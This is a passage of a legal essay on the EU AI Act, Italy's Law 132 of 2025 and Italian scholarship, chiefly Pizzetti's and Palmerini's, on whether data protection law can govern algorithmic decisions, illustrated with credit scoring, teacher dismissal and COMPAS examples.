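A statute on AI has to define AI. Roberta Angelini argues in her chapter (p. 294) that a shared definition is necessary. Without one, a product might count as AI in Italy and as ordinary software in France. The AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system for the whole Union as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system "may" also adapt after release, but it doesn't have to.

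The Act looks more like the law on lifts or toys than like the GDPR. It sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems. It also requires that people be informed about chatbots and deepfakes, and places few obligations on most other systems. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must test and document it, assess its conformity with the rules and attach the CE mark.

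The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The provider must examine its training data for likely biases and make the data as free of errors as possible. These duties fill the gap that the GDPR leaves for companies that only write the software. But the provider of a credit scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the objection to impact assessments applies here too. The Act applies whether or not the data are personal, but it would not help the harbour residents if the bank closed their branch because of its false district totals, since closing a branch is not on the high-risk list.

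The Act partly addresses the problem of Pizzetti's chain. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes one, takes on the provider's duties, and component suppliers must generally agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. But the Act does not create a way to pass the patient's correction back up the chain. Tosi (2025) expects the Act's harmonised rules to make data protection rights easier to exercise, though he doubts that other countries will copy the Act as they copied the GDPR.

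Soft law plays a smaller role in the Act than Pizzetti gave it. The Act's codes of conduct are mainly for systems outside the high-risk class. For high-risk systems, the Act relies heavily on technical standards, and a provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, a stronger benefit than a GDPR code can offer. For general-purpose models, the large models on which others build products, independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it, and such refusals are a common problem with voluntary rules.

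Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 adds national rules and leaves much of the detail to government decrees. It creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. In medicine, it allows AI to support diagnosis and the choice of treatment but reserves the decision for the doctor, and it gives patients a right to know that a doctor is using AI. The principle is sensible, but a tired doctor may defer to the AI's recommendation as readily as the loan officer does.

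### Who should supervise AI in Italy?

Cerrina Feroni wanted the Garante to supervise the AI Act in Italy. She wrote before the EU adopted the Act, and as the Garante's vice-president she had a stake in the outcome. Her main argument was that no other authority, existing or new, could match the Garante's practical and theoretical knowledge.

Her cases lend the claim some support. In 2021 the Garante fined the delivery company Deliveroo €2.5 million over its treatment of about 8,000 riders. The company recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds, kept the routes for six months and used opaque algorithms to assign orders and shifts. The Garante had to examine how an automated system managed people at work, which is close to what an authority supervising AI does. It also fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million over a face-recognition database of more than ten billion images.

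Law 132 gave the main roles to authorities other than the Garante, which keeps its existing powers over personal data. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) accredits and oversees the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) checks systems on the market. The financial supervisors remain responsible for their own sector, so the Bank of Italy would probably supervise the bank's scoring model.

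This arrangement is defensible because much of the AI Act is product safety law, some high-risk systems use no personal data, and checking whether a system is robust against attack is closer to a cybersecurity agency's work than to a privacy authority's. Its weakness is that AgID and ACN are less independent than the Garante. Parliament elects the Garante's members, whereas the two agencies answer to the government, which itself buys and uses AI. For uses such as policing and border control, the AI Act requires a data protection authority, or another body with equivalent guarantees of independence, to supervise.

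Cerrina Feroni expected the two sets of rules to apply side by side, and they do. A new Deliveroo case could involve ACN, because the AI Act treats systems that assign work based on behaviour as high-risk, and the Garante, because the system uses the riders' data. The company could satisfy one authority and still be fined by the other.

### The 2025 amendments

In November 2025, alongside its proposed changes to the GDPR, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards were late, and without them companies would have had to work out how to comply largely by themselves. The Commission also wanted to let more developers use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias.

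In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under this agreement, the harbour applicants would have to rely mainly on the GDPR until December 2027. The GDPR amendments were in a separate proposal, which the two institutions had not yet agreed on at that point.

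## How Italian legal scholars used and questioned the book

There is no known published review of Pizzetti's volume, so the evidence of its reception comes mainly from other scholars' footnotes. The best source is the constitutional law article by Colapietro and Moretti, where six of the 93 notes cite the book, each for a different chapter.

| Chapter | What they cite it for | How they use it |
|---|---|---|
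| Italiano | The dates and causes of the two AI "winters" | They summarise and accept it |
| Angelini | The need for a shared definition of AI | As support for their own view |
| Caselli | The Golem and Frankenstein's creature | They summarise and criticise it |
| Spina | AI's promise for personalised medicine | As the source for a list of benefits |
| D'Acquisto | How poor training data turn an occasional error into a systematic one | As the mechanism behind a legal argument |
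| Pizzetti | Codes of conduct and certification | As support, next to Council of Europe guidelines |

Carlo Colapietro is a professor of public law at Roma Tre University, and Alessandro Moretti was then a doctoral student there and at the Italian Institute of Technology. They state which parts each of them wrote. Moretti used the first three chapters in the table for his introduction to AI, and Colapietro used the other three in his sections on constitutional rights and the GDPR. The book is not cited in the conclusion or in the sections on discrimination and on data protection as a fundamental right.

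Most of these are passing citations. The scholars cite Italiano for dates and Angelini to support a point few would dispute. They disagree with only one contributor, Caselli, over a literary comparison.

Their use of Spina is a little odd. His subtitle includes the regulation of personal data, but they cite him for the benefits of AI in medicine, such as personalised treatment and round-the-clock, real-time monitoring of every aspect of a patient. A data protection lawyer might expect those uses to raise problems. They worry instead that machines could take the human contact out of care, and they cite other authors for that.

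D'Acquisto's chapter matters more to their argument, and it is where the article comes closest to engaging with the book. Colapietro wants to show that the GDPR's accuracy principle can prevent discriminatory decisions before anyone uses a system, and D'Acquisto explains how bad data do lasting damage.

Colapietro cites Pizzetti's own essay once. He hopes that outside certifiers with audit powers will keep AI systems from discriminating, and that codes will make the use of these systems more uniform. He admits that data protection practice had so far made little use of certification or codes. He does not ask whether a code could bind a whole chain of companies, which was Pizzetti's main concern in his companion chapter.

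### Where the larger ideas came from

The article's conclusion is close to the book's central argument. Moretti writes that data protection law applies directly to AI because it governs the data AI depends on, and that it can also serve as a model for new rules. But he cites others for this, including the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo, who called the GDPR a good starting point for emerging technologies, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who observed in June 2020 that data protection law already contained much of what the Commission proposed in its white paper on AI. The idea was widespread by then, so the resemblance is poor evidence of the book's influence.

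The article's best-known claim is that data protection is a precondition for exercising other freedoms. Moretti takes this partly from a book by Colapietro and partly from Pizzetti's 2016 work on European data protection law, not from the 2018 volume. In the 2016 work, Pizzetti wrote that in a digital society the right to data protection safeguards all the classic constitutional freedoms, and that giving it up would endanger every fundamental right.

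Moretti argues from constitutional law but reaches a position on regulation close to Pizzetti's. In January 2020, a bill in the French parliament proposed adding a charter on AI and algorithms to the preamble of the constitution. Moretti thinks such amendments are premature. He would keep the constitutional principles as they are and apply them through soft law and sector legislation, which lawmakers can change more easily.

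In a 2022 engineering thesis, Friso relies on the book for more of the explanation of the GDPR than the two constitutional lawyers do, including responsibility along a series of controllers, opacity and data protection by design. Friso doesn't dispute any of these points. Friso and the lawyers use the book mainly as a reference, and none of them tests its central claim that the GDPR is flexible enough to protect people in the world of AI.

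### A rival view from Pisa

Palmerini's *Algoritmi e decisioni automatizzate*, written in early 2020 just after the Commission's white paper, poses a fuller challenge, though it does not cite the book. She accepts that the GDPR was then the only legislation on algorithmic decisions and calls the data protection perspective "logically essential", but she objects to relying on it alone.

One of her premises is that the GDPR deals with a general phenomenon largely by giving rights to individuals. Someone who successfully contests a decision gets that decision changed, but the algorithm stays as it was. If few people complain, and each complaint affects only one case, companies have little reason to check their systems.

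Palmerini's other premise is that much of the harm involves no breach of data protection law. The ledger in the bank example was wrong, but she is interested in systems that cause harm with correct data. One of her cases is the dismissal of teachers in Washington, D.C., based on their pupils' test results, although a single class is too small a sample to judge a teacher by.

Suppose every teacher in a city is equally good, each class has 25 pupils, and chance alone makes a pupil's yearly progress vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The class average then varies with a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points. If the city dismisses every teacher whose class falls more than 2 points below the norm, it will dismiss about 16% of them because of bad luck. Every mark in the file may be accurate and up to date, in which case a dismissed teacher would have nothing to correct.

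Correct data can also measure the wrong thing. Palmerini cites a 2019 article in *Science* on an algorithm in the American health system that used past spending on care as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because spending also reflected differences in wealth. Another example is a car insurer that charges more for driving at night. It groups people driving home from nightclubs with people driving home from a night shift, although the shift workers may have no more accidents than average.

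### The cases that data protection misses

Palmerini thinks Article 22, the GDPR's most specific protection, covers too little because it applies only to wholly automated decisions. In most cases, software only advises a person who then decides. In *Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a reoffending score from a program called COMPAS at sentencing because the score was only one factor among several. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the program produced about twice as many false positives for Black defendants as for white ones. A judge who considers such a score alongside other factors can still pass on its bias.

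Targeted advertising is another gap. A company may use what it knows about someone's addiction to sell to that person, but it is doubtful whether sending an advertisement counts as a "decision". The effect also varies, since most people ignore aggressive marketing but a few are badly affected by it.

Decisions about groups are harder still. Suppose police software recommends more patrols in one district. The extra officers identify more offenders there, the district's figures get worse, and its reputation suffers. Everyone who lives there bears the consequences, although nobody has made a decision about any particular resident. Palmerini says data protection law has no remedy for this. She distinguishes it from an online shop that sets prices by postcode, where each customer's price depends on that customer's own address and Article 22 could therefore apply. (Policing is also outside the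 GDPR for a more basic reason, since a separate directive covers it.)

Some systems affect people without using personal data. For example, a law firm might turn a client away because a program that analysed only the legal dispute rated the case as weak. The GDPR does not apply to that analysis.

Palmerini also thinks that strict data protection can sometimes hurt the people it is supposed to help. The American lender ZestFinance used many variables, some apparently irrelevant, to make small loans to people whom ordinary lenders rejected. A rigid reading of the minimisation principle might have prevented these loans. But she later cites the same company as a warning, because its variables included spelling mistakes in the application, which put recent immigrants at a disadvantage. The two points are compatible, but they show how hard it would be to write a general rule about how much data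 a lender should have.

### What Palmerini would add

She wants legislators to regulate how developers build algorithms. The model should be statistically sound and precise enough to distinguish the night worker from the clubber, and its training data should be relevant and representative. Experts should also be able to check its results. She wants certifiers to examine a system's quality and public bodies to keep monitoring its output.

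She bases her case for permanent monitoring on how people have discovered bias. St George's Hospital medical school in London trained a selection program on the judgements of earlier admissions panels, and the program learned to associate certain surnames and birthplaces with weaker candidates. The school corrected it only after Britain's Commission for Racial Equality condemned the admissions policy. A single rejected applicant could hardly have found the pattern, because it shows up only across many applications.

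Palmerini considers a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero that the data protection authority should also supervise the ethical and social effects of algorithms. He reasons that all these systems process data. She prefers to divide supervision by sector, because no single authority could realistically build expertise in medicine, banking, insurance and online commerce. Existing regulators could supervise the algorithms in their own fields.

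### The best reply for the book

A defender of the book could dispute how far the GDPR depends on individual complaints. Duties such as impact assessment and data protection by design bind the controller even if nobody objects, and an authority can order changes to a whole system. The Garante's action against Deliveroo, for example, concerned the treatment of thousands of riders. Palmerini does make an exception for the general principles on collecting and processing data, but that exception is large enough to weaken her claim that the algorithm is unaffected.

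The defender could also point out that Palmerini takes two of her models, impact assessment and certification, from the GDPR, and says they can already do part of the job. Pizzetti had also recommended certification, in his chapter in *Regolare la tecnologia*. They disagree mostly about who should set the standard. Pizzetti was willing to leave much of that to associations and authorities, whereas Palmerini wants binding rules on what counts as a sound algorithm.

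Her position is stronger here, because a certificate is only useful if its criteria are good. In the example of the teachers, someone has to decide that 25 pupils are too few to judge a teacher by. Otherwise, a certifier could truthfully report that the test marks are accurate and secure, and the city would still dismiss 160 good teachers.

The GDPR's requirement of fairness may offer the best defence. Palmerini herself says that its flexibility lets it protect people where Article 22 does not apply. An authority could reasonably find it unfair to infer a patient's medical needs from past spending, even if every figure is correct. The Court of Justice has since narrowed some of the other gaps by extending Article 22 to scores that a lender relies on heavily and by recognising a right to an explanation.

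None of this helps the law firm's client, and it does little for the residents of the heavily patrolled district. Pizzetti had urged lawyers to apply the experience of data protection to anonymous data too, but this was a goal for the field and did not extend the scope of the GDPR. Palmerini's argument is stronger in these cases. The AI Act is also largely consistent with her position, since it imposes design and monitoring duties for high-risk systems, though it would not cover some of her examples either.

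The debate has since moved in the same direction. Palmerini (2023), in *Decisioni algoritmiche e diritto dei dati*, returned to the limits of data protection and called for "an integrated strategy" for regulating algorithms. Rinaldi, in a doctoral thesis at Trento, asked whether a special law for AI might become a new "law of the horse", an American expression for a legal subject that has a topic but no principles of its own. By 2024, when Falletta and Marsano published *Intelligenza artificiale e protezione dei dati personali*, the question had become how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

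### Pizzetti's later view

Pizzetti returned to these problems in his later Giappichelli volume on the GDPR and the amended Italian code. The contributors wrote most of it between late 2019 and early 2020, but difficulties on Pizzetti's side delayed printing, and his introduction mentions events of 31 December 2020.

Its table of contents shows that Pizzetti was willing to question the regulation. In the last chapter of the first part, he asks whether the GDPR, like the amended Italian code, is a half-taken opportunity or a demanding framework that tests the authorities. He also gives seven pages to the GDPR provisions that raise the most serious problems for AI. This is more a change of emphasis than of mind, since he had already said in 2018 that the GDPR was in a way outdated from the start.

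In the introduction, Pizzetti still calls data protection law the strongest regulatory protection for people's rights and freedoms. But he now gives more space to economic aims, such as sharing data within the EU and competing with the United States and China in AI. He also expects several authorities, including those for competition and communications, to share the supervision of data. This brings him somewhat closer to Palmerini, although he still gives the data protection authorities the leading role.

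D'Acquisto and Bifulco return with more practical subjects. D'Acquisto writes about trust in digital technology and, according to Pizzetti, warns again against sacrificing the quality of data to collect more of it. Bifulco, who wrote about spontaneous order in 2018, now examines codes of conduct and deontological rules, including the constitutional limits on their flexibility.

Pizzetti advised letting the authorities adapt the existing rules first. He wanted them to publish a regular European overview of personal data and develop shared guiding criteria, including ethical ones. Legislators could amend the law later, once the framework had settled. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than four months after the last events he mentions.
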